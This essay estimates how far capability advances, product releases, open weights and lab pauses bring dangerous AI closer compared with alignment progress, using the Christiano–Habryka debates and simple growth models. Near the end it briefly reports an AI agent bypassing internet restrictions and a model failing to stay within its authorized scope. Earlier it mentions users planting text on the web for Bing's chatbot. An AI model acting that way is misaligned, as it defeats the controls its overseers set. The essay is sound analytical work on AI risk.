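Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment, warned researchers in 2023 that small advances in capabilities can have large effects later. It illustrated this with two exponential curves. One started slightly above the other and crossed the line marking lethal AI much sooner.

Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, replied that the increase in the graph wasn't small. It brought the deadline closer by a third to a half of all the time remaining, so it equaled all the progress everybody else would make in the time it saved. He thought an effect of that size would take something like a method for training a model as good as GPT-3 with the compute used for its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2. He argued that compounding adds nothing to the estimate on an exponential curve, so the estimator only has to ask how long the rest of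 the field would have needed to make the same progress now.

Conjecture answered that it had meant the graph only to illustrate compounding, and gave an example with money. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and this grows by 20% a year, it becomes much larger after ten years. This is true, but the time saved doesn't grow if total investment grows at the same rate. Suppose the total starts at $100 billion. After ten years the extra money has become about $12 billion and the total about $619 billion, so the extra is still 2% of the total and still puts the field 40 days ahead, as it did in the first year.

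Shah is right about exponential growth. Another researcher in the exchange agreed with him on that, but thought compounding might matter if growth were faster than exponential. It does, in a limited way. Suppose progress feeds on itself, so that capability *C* grows according to:

d*C*/d*t* = *aC*^1.5

The growth rate, *aC*^0.5, now doubles each time capability quadruples. Solving the equation shows that capability becomes infinite after *T* = 2/(*a*√*C*) years, where *C* is its present level. Nothing real becomes infinite, but capability passes any very high threshold shortly before then. Since *T* is proportional to 1/√*C*, an advance that raises capability by a proportion *e* saves:

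time saved = *T* × (1 − 1/√(1 + *e*))

A 10% gain saves 4.7% of the remaining time. That is about 3.3 months with six years left and about five weeks with two years left, so the same gain saves three times as much time if it comes four years earlier.

The equal-progress method still works here. With six years left, the field would take 3.3 months to improve by 10% on its own, and with two years left it would take five weeks. The method works for any growth whose speed depends only on how far the field has already got, because an advance then lets everyone skip part of the path and continue as before. It would be a mistake to calculate the time saved by an early advance using the higher speed that the field will reach later.

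The exponent of 1.5 is only an illustration, and it would be far too high for effective compute. If effective compute now grows 15-fold a year, an exponent of 1.5 would make it infinite within nine months, while an exponent of about 1.06 would make it infinite in six years. With the lower exponent, a 10% gain in effective compute would bring that point about 13 days closer if it were six years away, and about 4 days closer if it were two years away.

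### Whether AI research now speeds itself up

Growth of this kind requires AI to speed up the research that improves it, and to keep doing so as new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition by multiplying three quantities:

- the return to research, meaning how much algorithmic efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort, after allowing for ideas that get harder to find
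- the increase in effective research effort when AI becomes more capable
- the increase in capability when algorithms become more efficient

If the product is greater than one, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and computers stays fixed. This corresponds to an exponent above one in the equation for self-feeding growth. If the product is below one, AI still speeds up research, but progress slows unless people add researchers or computers.

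The paper sets the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to triple each year. It uses 6.5 ECI points as the effect of algorithms on capability, so reaching the threshold would require each additional point to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and its engineers have reported working four times as productively with AI. This implies that research effort rises by about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56.

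Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true product could be lower, but it could also be much higher. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of one. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the reported productivity gain exceeds it. But part of Ho's 10-fold may come from larger training runs, which software research alone can't supply, so this doesn't prove that AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the paper's calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

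An acceleration may also stop. Suppose training consists of two processes, each using half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even if they reduce that process's compute to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. AI may also get better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding, without improving as much at the broader skills that would make a system dangerous. In that case, the feedback would bring dangerous AI closer by less than the benchmark scores suggest.

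Forecasters have revised their estimates of how strong the feedback is. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's update of its forecasting model, separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Once AI has automated research, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last only if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the model's simulations, the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until developers get more compute. The group also moved its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

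Newer evidence suggests that the early speed-up is substantial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

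Few people had expected a speed-up this large. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR itself raised most of the good reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look better by comparison. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap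 for going faster.

A doubling of speed doesn't show that the product has passed one, because a single spurt could also cause it. The doubling does reduce the estimate of how much time one advance saves. If effective compute at the leading company grows 1.9 times as fast as in the original example, a 20% gain saves 13 days instead of 25.

### How much of the head start persists

Persistence is the fraction of an advance's head start that remains when dangerous AI arrives. If a rival would have discovered the same method a year before then, developers would have had it in time anyway, so almost none of the head start remains.

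The time between independent discoveries of the same thing varies too much for history to provide a standard delay. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone with the US patent office on the same day in 1876, while Newton worked out calculus about ten years before Leibniz did. These famous cases are also a biased sample. Other people usually stop looking for a result once somebody publishes it, so nobody learns how long they would have taken.

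AI examples have the same problem. Epoch AI observes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months. This suggests that big advances don't stay exclusive for long, but DeepSeek already knew that such a model was possible and might have taken longer without OpenAI's example.

Conjecture and Christiano disagreed about how much progress was slowed by the delayed spread of chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said that a small group of AI Dungeon players knew of the technique for a few years before it spread, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano doubted that the game was the source. He thought the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, that people in labs had already discussed it many times, and that any delay had almost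 no effect on when advanced AI would arrive. If he is right, the technique's persistence was close to zero, because anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would have tried it.

Conjecture argues more generally that research isn't an efficient market. Few people work at the cutting edge, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the others for years. It's probably best to estimate the delay separately for each advance. The delay will be short for a trick that anyone can test in an afternoon, but it may be long for an idea that depends on an unusual combination of skills or on an approach that most of the field has abandoned.

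Suppose that the chance of rediscovery is the same every year. If *m* is the median delay and dangerous AI is *t* years away, the chance that nobody else would have found the idea by then is 2^(−*t*/*m*):

| Median delay before others find it | Persistence, dangerous AI 2 years away | Persistence, dangerous AI 6 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 0.02% |
| 2 years | 50% | 13% |
| 5 years | 76% | 44% |
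| 10 years | 87% | 66% |

These percentages slightly understate the effect, because people who get a method early can use it to make other discoveries sooner. A 20% gain is worth about 1.2 ECI points. If each point adds 9% to research effort, that is about 10% more effort. If discoveries increase with the square root of effort, the field makes 5% more algorithmic progress during a one-year lead. Algorithms account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute in the 15-fold example, so the field ends the year about a week further ahead. This is an upper estimate, because the 9% is probably too high.

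Conjecture also objected that if every alignment researcher publishes capabilities work because somebody else would soon have done it, their small accelerations add up. A researcher deciding about one paper can reasonably take other people's behaviour as given, but a funder or laboratory setting a policy for hundreds of papers can't, because the people who would otherwise have made the same discoveries may be following that policy too.

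### How much of the jump passes through

A jump in AI progress today may not bring dangerous AI closer by the same amount, even if nobody else would have found the idea. Christiano considered it very plausible that making AI look one year more advanced now would bring later milestones only half a year closer. This pass-through of one half doesn't include any effect of other people's rediscoveries on the final date.

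His reason was that other processes also determine the date. Companies have to invest more and build products, computers have to improve, and people have to train for the field. More impressive AI can speed these up, but by less than a year, because they take time in themselves. He gave a historical example with the same ratio. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, he thought AI might have reached its 2023 level in about 2018, five years early.

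Two extreme cases from the same debate show what the pass-through fraction depends on. In the first, pressing a button completes half of the remaining capabilities research at once, and then all research stops until the date when that half would otherwise have been finished. Dangerous AI still arrives on the original date, so the pass-through is zero despite the enormous jump. In the second, the only step left before AGI is to use up an overhang, which is capability that existing systems already allow but nobody has yet developed. Using it up brings AGI immediately, so the pass-through is 100%.

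Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar extreme case, in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough training compute to exploit them. If algorithms are already ahead of compute, a further improvement has no effect until developers get more compute, so the supply of chips and power determines when dangerous AI arrives.

The same paper's model of research gives a way to test Christiano's guess. Let *g* be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and let *E* be the percentage increase in the rate of discovery when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If *E* is below one, a lead in efficiency makes the next percentage gain harder to achieve. A small lead then shrinks at a rate of (1 − *E*)*g*, while growing research inputs keep the rest of the field moving. The fraction that remains after *t* years is:

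remaining fraction ≈ e^(−(1 − *E*)*gt*)

Suppose again that discoveries increase with the square root of research effort. With the paper's figures and no help from AI, *E* is 0.5. Since algorithms triple in efficiency each year, 19% of the lead remains after three years. If AI helps with research as much as Anthropic's engineers reported, *E* rises to about 0.78 and about half of the lead remains, which happens to match Christiano's guess. If the feedback reaches the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, *E* is one and the whole lead remains.

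This rough calculation suggests that pass-through rises as AI does more of the research. Christiano made his guess in 2023, when AI did little of that work. METR's findings are a reason to use a higher fraction now, unless the supply of computers has become the main constraint.

Preliminary, unpublished work from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI progress, also suggests a higher fraction. One of its researchers reported that he and his colleagues had studied advances in AI and other technologies, and found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If a technology that usually improves by 30% a year jumps by an extra 30% and then continues at its usual rate, it stays a year ahead of schedule, which means the pass-through is one.

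The researcher himself didn't think this refuted Christiano. His best guess was still that faster progress now leads to slower progress later, because researchers draw on a limited stock of advances. The group hadn't tested that idea because it was trying to explain progress that wasn't slowing down. The records are also so noisy that failing to find a slowdown is weak evidence that there was none. A range from one half to one seems reasonable, with lower values for an advance that depends on computers nobody has built yet.

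Leaving aside any new investment that the advance attracts, the pieces combine as follows:

catastrophe shift ≈ ln(1 + *e*)/*k* × persistence × pass-through

Suppose the 20% gain is worth 25 days and dangerous AI is four years away. If others would have found the method after a median of two years and half of the jump passes through, the catastrophe shift is about three days. If they would have needed ten years and the whole jump passes through, the shift is about 19 days. If they would have needed six months and half passes through, the shift is about an hour, plus at most a few days from discoveries people made while they had the method early. For most papers, how soon someone else would have had the idea therefore deserves more attention than the exact growth rate of effective compute.

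## Estimating what a public release does to the timetable

A company can bring dangerous AI closer without discovering anything, because releasing a product can change what others do. Software developers had been using similar language models for months when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the chatbot still surprised the public and alarmed Google. The equal-progress method doesn't apply directly to such a release, because there may be no gain in effective compute to convert into days. An estimator has to work out how other people respond and how much sooner dangerous AI arrives as a result.

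### How a release changes what others do

Investment is the easiest response to quantify. A successful product leads investors to expect profits from AI, and some of what they invest goes into building stronger models.

A public release may also make rivals hurry. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison highlighted a report that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. If so, rivalry was both a cause and a result of the release, and something similar would probably have reached the public soon anyway.

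Public attention can speed up AI development by drawing new researchers into the field, but it can also slow it by drawing in regulators. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* that OpenAI had reduced risk from AI on net, mainly because its products let society discuss AI in concrete terms. A commenter agreed that the public had started to take the risk more seriously. He thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing similar products, but that people might not have noticed the danger if the products had arrived more slowly. If attention leads to rules that delay dangerous AI, this part of the catastrophe shift is negative.

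Other developers learn from a release even if the company publishes no technical details, because they see what is possible. If the company also publishes the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), those developers can run and modify the model themselves.

These effects overlap. An estimator who counts Google's extra spending as money shouldn't count it again as rivalry.

### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

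The best documented attempt to quantify a release's effect is in the comments to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT came out. In the post, Christiano defended his earlier work on RLHF at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

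Christiano found the figure unreasonable at first. Many other things had influenced investment, including Google's decisions, the surprising effectiveness of the Transformer and the release of GPT-3. He thought that if each had as large an effect as Habryka claimed for ChatGPT, together they would explain far more than all the variation in investment.

Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was $200–500 billion a year and varied by about 50% from year to year, depending on the market and on which products succeeded. He attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to the success of ChatGPT and its competitors. His $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT was 8–20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product of recent years.

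Christiano accepted this once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. He also corrected his own objection. The variances of independent causes add up, and each variance is the square of that cause's typical effect. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, even though those effects sum to $1 trillion.

An extra $10 billion on a total of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that this would bring AGI 1 to 2 weeks closer, or less than a week closer if the increase lasted only one year. He didn't publish a calculation, but he listed what the estimate would depend on, including how fast investment was already growing and how quickly its returns diminish.

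Simple assumptions give similar figures. Suppose that investment would otherwise grow by 50% a year and accounts for a third of progress toward dangerous AI. A permanent 2% increase in investment puts it 18 days ahead of schedule, and a 5% increase puts it 44 days ahead. Since investment accounts for a third of progress, dangerous AI would arrive 6 to 15 days sooner. An increase that lasts one year adds 2–5% of a year's investment, or 7 to 18 days' worth, and would bring dangerous AI 2 to 6 days sooner.

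Because the release affected more than investment, Christiano also estimated what would have happened if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. He thought AGI would probably have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later. He added that the number of people entering the field might matter more than the change in dates.

Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the money that ChatGPT attracted to be 3 to 5 times as harmful as the average dollar in AI, because more of it would go directly toward AGI. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, and because he expected the extra investment to attract still more.

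The weight makes sense for a total broad enough to include spending by Tesla and governments, since a dollar spent on self-driving cars probably does less to bring dangerous AI closer than a dollar spent on language models. But another commenter doubted the total. He calculated that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, each could hire about 55,000 people for AI, though each had only roughly 100,000 to 200,000 employees in all. He guessed that the large companies were investing closer to $50 billion combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's share to nearly 7%. An estimator who uses this narrower total should also use a smaller weight, because the total already leaves out some of the spending that the weight was meant to discount.

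Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, after the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users. Willison thought a figure of more than 30 million was much more reliable, because it came from people with knowledge of the numbers, while the UBS figure relied on a company that estimates web traffic. The lower figure would still be a remarkable success after two months, but it weakens the case for such a large revision.

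### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

If ChatGPT brought dangerous AI several weeks closer, RLHF is responsible only for the part of that change that wouldn't have happened without it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which by his figures comes to 4 to 8 weeks. If RLHF accounted for only a tenth of the impact, and Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks for the total is right, its share is less than three days.

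Two OpenAI models offered a rough test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly. For text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, it used reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second model that predicts people's ratings. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released before people had noticed how good language models had become. He expected training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

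Users disagreed about how much the models had improved after text-davinci-002. One person who had worked with the models on most days for a year saw a large improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one after that. Another had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and found its dialogue unimpressive, but he thought ChatGPT was better almost as soon as he tried it.

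OpenAI may have trained text-davinci-003 on different data, which would make the comparison overstate the benefit of RLHF. The comparison could also understate it, because text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, which some researchers count as a form of RLHF. If they are right, the gap between the models measures only the benefit of one version of RLHF over another.

*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* points to a much larger effect. In its InstructGPT work, OpenAI measured which answers people preferred when they gave the models instructions, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters did as well as one with 175 billion, about a hundred times as many. If that counted as a hundredfold gain in effective compute, it would be worth about 20 months of progress at 15-fold growth a year. But a small model that follows instructions well can win that comparison without being nearly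 as capable as the large model at harder tasks.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved badly with users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had made the difference in whether a company could sell its product.

Another commenter thought, as Gwern did, that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly. The chatbot repeated itself a lot, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had full RLHF training. Gwern pointed out that average test scores are a poor guide to how a product will behave when people deliberately abuse it. Users were also planting text on the web for Bing to find, a problem the earlier models didn't have.

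Sydney supports the view that avoiding terrible answers matters more to a company than improving typical ones, and RLHF may be especially good at preventing terrible answers. But Sydney is only weak evidence that no other method would have worked, because nobody in the debate knew how Microsoft had trained it.

Christiano also argued that someone else would have developed RLHF. He expected John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, to have done "this or something else equally good" without the earlier research. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. He also said that no capabilities lab except Anthropic had built its own RLHF system, and many of Anthropic's staff came from OpenAI. This is a good reason to doubt that RLHF was about to appear everywhere, but companies might still have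 adopted it once chatbots became valuable.

Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. Those figures are consistent, since 0.2–0.4% of four years is 3 to 6 days. He thought there were reasonable arguments for a higher or lower figure.

### What investment has done since

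An extra $10 billion now looks small. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77% this year, from $410 billion to $725 billion. Not all of that $725 billion is for AI, but $10 billion is only 1.4% of it.

ChatGPT was responsible for only part of the boom, since better models, growing revenue and competition would have attracted much of the money anyway. Christiano had suggested asking how many dollars of investment the release moved forward, and by how long. The size of the boom makes this a better question than it was in 2023.

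He thought the public would probably have realized how good language models were when OpenAI released GPT-4, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the whole boom would otherwise have started then, and investment accounts for a third of progress, ChatGPT brought dangerous AI about five weeks closer. By the same calculation, Habryka's figure of 8 to 16 weeks would require ChatGPT to have started the boom roughly six to eleven months early.

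But investors may respond mostly to what the best models can do. In that case, ChatGPT's release date made little difference once GPT-4 was available. A participant in another 2023 debate described both possibilities and guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. If a third of progress comes from investment, the midpoint between zero and five weeks is about two and a half weeks, which falls within Christiano's range. The estimate still depends on when the boom would have started without ChatGPT, which nobody can observe.

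### How much a whole company changes

That other debate was about whether Anthropic's existence had made the race worse. One commenter guessed that it had brought dangerous AI 3 to 5 months closer over the previous nine months, mainly because competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. He thought hardly anyone else was close to OpenAI at the time, so one more rival made a large difference.

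The commenter's opponent objected that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months, because OpenAI had already developed the technology and its researchers would have kept working on stronger models whether or not the public could use the current one. The commenter replied that his own figure was probably too low, because earlier releases attract money and talent that speed up later work. But most of that money and talent would have arrived before dangerous AI anyway. If it arrives three months early, it is hard to see why dangerous AI should arrive more than three months early.

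Even if half of the commenter's 3 to 5 months carried over to the date of dangerous AI, that date would shift by only 1.5 to 2.5 months. The shift should be smaller if pressure from Anthropic affected the timing of OpenAI's releases more than the timing of its model development.

*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* says that Anthropic still shortens timelines "at least a little", but not much. It argues that the company continues to press OpenAI to release products with less care. It also says that Anthropic's founding probably shortened timelines significantly, but that this matters less now that several companies are racing.

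Another commenter, responding to Critch, guessed that without OpenAI's decisions to scale up GPT-2 into GPT-3 and to invest in RLHF, nobody would have developed anything like ChatGPT for another 3 to 7 years, though he wasn't very confident in the number. This estimate and the claim that Google was only six months behind could both be right, because the two commenters had different counterfactuals in mind. Google may have been six months away once OpenAI had published GPT-3, but much further away if OpenAI had never made those decisions.

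The published figures therefore measure very different things:

| What changed | Who made the estimate | How much closer dangerous AI came |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| $10 billion of extra investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| Anthropic's existence, over nine months | A commenter | 3–5 months |
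| OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | A commenter on Critch's post | 3–7 years |

The distinction between a company and its products also matters for assigning blame. *AI #16*, a newsletter, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as losing sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT had already done "something really bad". The newsletter suggests that starting OpenAI was a more likely mistake than the launch, unless the harm came from getting everyone excited about AI.

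### Whether early language models gave alignment a head start

The 3-to-7-year estimate assumes that those years would have been useful for alignment. Another commenter on Critch's post doubted this. Language models had shown that some earlier assumptions about AI were wrong, including the assumption that an advanced system would have to pursue goals of its own. If researchers had spent several more years working from those assumptions, most of their work might have been useless. By this argument, OpenAI brought dangerous AI closer, but it also let useful alignment work start sooner.

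The person who had made the estimate agreed it was fair to frame the question as how much time passes between when researchers can make real technical progress and when AGI arrives. He thought language models would probably have appeared a fairly predictable time before AGI in any case, because they are useful enough to drive its development.

Suppose OpenAI brought language models forward by three years, and useful alignment work can't start without them. If AGI also arrives three years earlier, researchers have the same amount of time to prepare, so the differential is zero. If AGI arrives only one year earlier, the alignment shift is three years and the catastrophe shift is one year, so researchers gain two years.

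Whether AGI arrives one year earlier or three depends on what limits progress. If the limit is how cheap computers are, early language models give researchers something to study without changing when AGI arrives. If AGI depends on a series of discoveries, making one of them earlier can bring all the later ones forward. The commenter thought the second case was closer to reality, so he considered OpenAI's effect mostly harmful.

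The assumption that alignment work was useless before language models is too strong. Christiano and his colleagues published their first RLHF results in 2017, before GPT-2, and theoretical work may not need language models. If half the earlier work was useful, bringing everything forward by three years loses a year and a half of useful research.

The argument is also a much better defence of building language models than of releasing ChatGPT. Researchers could already use GPT-3 before ChatGPT came out. Christiano noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant and used it for research without creating much excitement. He argued that critics of a company's marketing should object to the hype it creates, because the safety research itself speeds up progress much less.

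### Releasing a model's weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an estimator can use the lag between open and closed models to estimate roughly how long other people would have waited for an equally good one without the release. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models took about three months, on average, to match the best closed ones. In 2024, using different measures, it had estimated a lag of about a year.

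Some gap remains in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index in late September. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Those points don't convert directly into months, so the three-month figure is still only a guide and could be out of date.

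If a company published the weights of today's best closed model, developers who rely on open models might save about three months. A release like Xiaomi's saves them less, because two other open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored only one or two points lower in the same comparison. Without Xiaomi's model, developers could have used one of those or waited for the next release.

The release saves followers three months, which brings dangerous AI closer only if a follower would build it first or if the leader reacts. If there is a 10% chance that a follower would be first, and it would finish earlier by half of the time saved, the expected shift is between four and five days. If only a tenth of the head start persists, because an equally good open model would have appeared three months later anyway, the shift falls to about half a day.

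The leader may also learn from a release. If its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a published technique that raises that compute by 1% saves it about 1.3 days, or less if it would soon have found the technique itself. Closed products can reveal useful information too. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* suggests that Anthropic revealed little about reasoning models until OpenAI and DeepSeek had thoroughly exposed that line of research. A release adds little if several companies have already shown how to do the same thing.

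Open weights carry a risk that these averages may not show. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't withdraw it if it proves dangerous, as it could with a closed model. If the leading companies later agreed to pause, developers with good open models could continue, and would be more likely to determine the timetable.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Companies can also push the date back. Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This training was meant to prepare models for deployment. OpenAI (2026) adds in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

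A two-week pause delays dangerous AI by at most about two weeks, because the company can then resume its original plan. The delay is probably shorter, because researchers can improve their code and analyse earlier results while training is stopped, and new computer chips continue to arrive. Researchers may therefore be able to work faster when training resumes.

Rivals can reduce the delay further. Suppose OpenAI would have deployed the first dangerous AI on day 1,000 and its closest rival on day 1,005. A two-week pause moves OpenAI's date to day 1,014, but the rival still deploys on day 1,005, so the pause delays dangerous AI by five days. If the rival was already ahead, the pause makes no direct difference.

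Nobody knows who will build dangerous AI first, so the estimator has to average over the possibilities. For example, there might be a 40% chance that a rival is already ahead of OpenAI, a 30% chance that OpenAI leads by a week, and a 30% chance that it leads by more than two weeks. In that case, even if the pause delays all of OpenAI's work by the full two weeks, it would delay dangerous AI by only about six days on average. Anthropic's lead on the Artificial Analysis index is a reason to take seriously the possibility that a rival is ahead, though the index covers only models that companies have made available.

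A pause could have a larger effect if other companies joined it or if it led to regulation. But Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he expected some rivals to be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit people who wanted to work at the frontier. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it justifies staying in the race, but it is still a reason not to assume that other companies will slow down if one does.

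In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). Stopping tool use could slow research more than stopping a training run, because it prevents AI agents from writing code and running experiments. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed length. Even so, it can't directly delay research by much longer than it lasts.

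Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Cancelling the release doesn't undo the research behind the model, which OpenAI had already built. If the company uses the model internally, it may still speed up the next one.

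Without a public release, however, competitors have less to learn from and less reason to hurry, and OpenAI earns less money. The lost revenue can be estimated with the same assumptions as ChatGPT's $10 billion. If a release that would raise OpenAI's revenue by $7 billion a year comes three months late, OpenAI loses $1.75 billion, or 0.24% of the $725 billion that the four large technology companies plan to spend in 2026. If OpenAI would have invested all of the lost revenue in AI, and investment accounts for a third of progress, the loss delays dangerous AI by about seven hours. With Habryka's weight of 3 to 5, the delay is about a day. The effect on rivals could be larger, but only if they would have released or trained something sooner in response to OpenAI's release.

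## Estimating how much sooner an advance brings alignment

The alignment shift is harder to estimate than the catastrophe shift because nobody has a measure of alignment progress comparable to effective compute. Estimating it requires judging how much alignment work remains, which part will finish last, and whether the advance speeds up that part.

### How much work remains

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP, to impossible. (P versus NP is the open mathematical problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) In April 2026 an alignment researcher tried to quantify this scale by comparing the person-years spent on each example.

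He got most of the figures by asking AI models for rough estimates. For steam engines he counted only people who worked mainly on safety, such as boiler inspectors. He couldn't separate safety from the rest of rocketry, so for Apollo he counted everything from the first rocket equation onwards.

| Problem | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
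| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

He then asked how far the older fields had got after as much work as alignment has had. Steam engineers had done 10,000 person-years of work, roughly the middle of his range for alignment, by the 1880s, when they were close to finishing. Rocket engineers had done that much by about 1950, when they were still planning improvements to captured German V-2s. Alignment seemed to him less advanced than steam safety at that stage and more advanced than rocketry, so he judged it harder than the steam engine and probably easier than Apollo. He guessed the work is 10–20% done.

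If 10,000 person-years is 10–20% of the job, another 40,000 to 90,000 remain. Across his whole range for past work, the remainder could be from about 14,000 to 243,000 person-years.

These numbers are very rough. ChatGPT's estimates of past alignment work tended to be higher than Claude's, and he couldn't find a clear reason, so he used the lowest and highest figures from either model. The 10–20% is his own impression. The method also assumes that past work counts toward the solution. If alignment is more like P versus NP, most of that work may prove irrelevant, and spending more money may not help much because few people can do the work that matters.

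Because the field is growing, the uncertainty has less effect on the date. Suppose cumulative work on alignment grows by 25% a year. Going from 10% to 100% of the work needed would then take about ten years, and starting from 20% would take about seven. The researcher thought alignment was unlikely to be ready in time, and proposed more than doubling the field's growth rate. In this example, growth of 50% a year would cut the wait to between four and six years.

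Uncertainty about the total work alignment requires greatly affects the estimate for a single advance. Suppose an advance saves 20 person-years of work and the field grows by 25% a year. The advance brings alignment closer by almost two days if the whole job takes 18,000 person-years, but by only three hours if it takes 270,000, because the field would be much larger by the end. Both figures assume that any person-year of work can replace any other.

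### Work that more people can't speed up

Soares rejects that assumption in a 2022 note. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years. The steps within a chain have to be done in order, so each chain takes 25 years however many people work on it.

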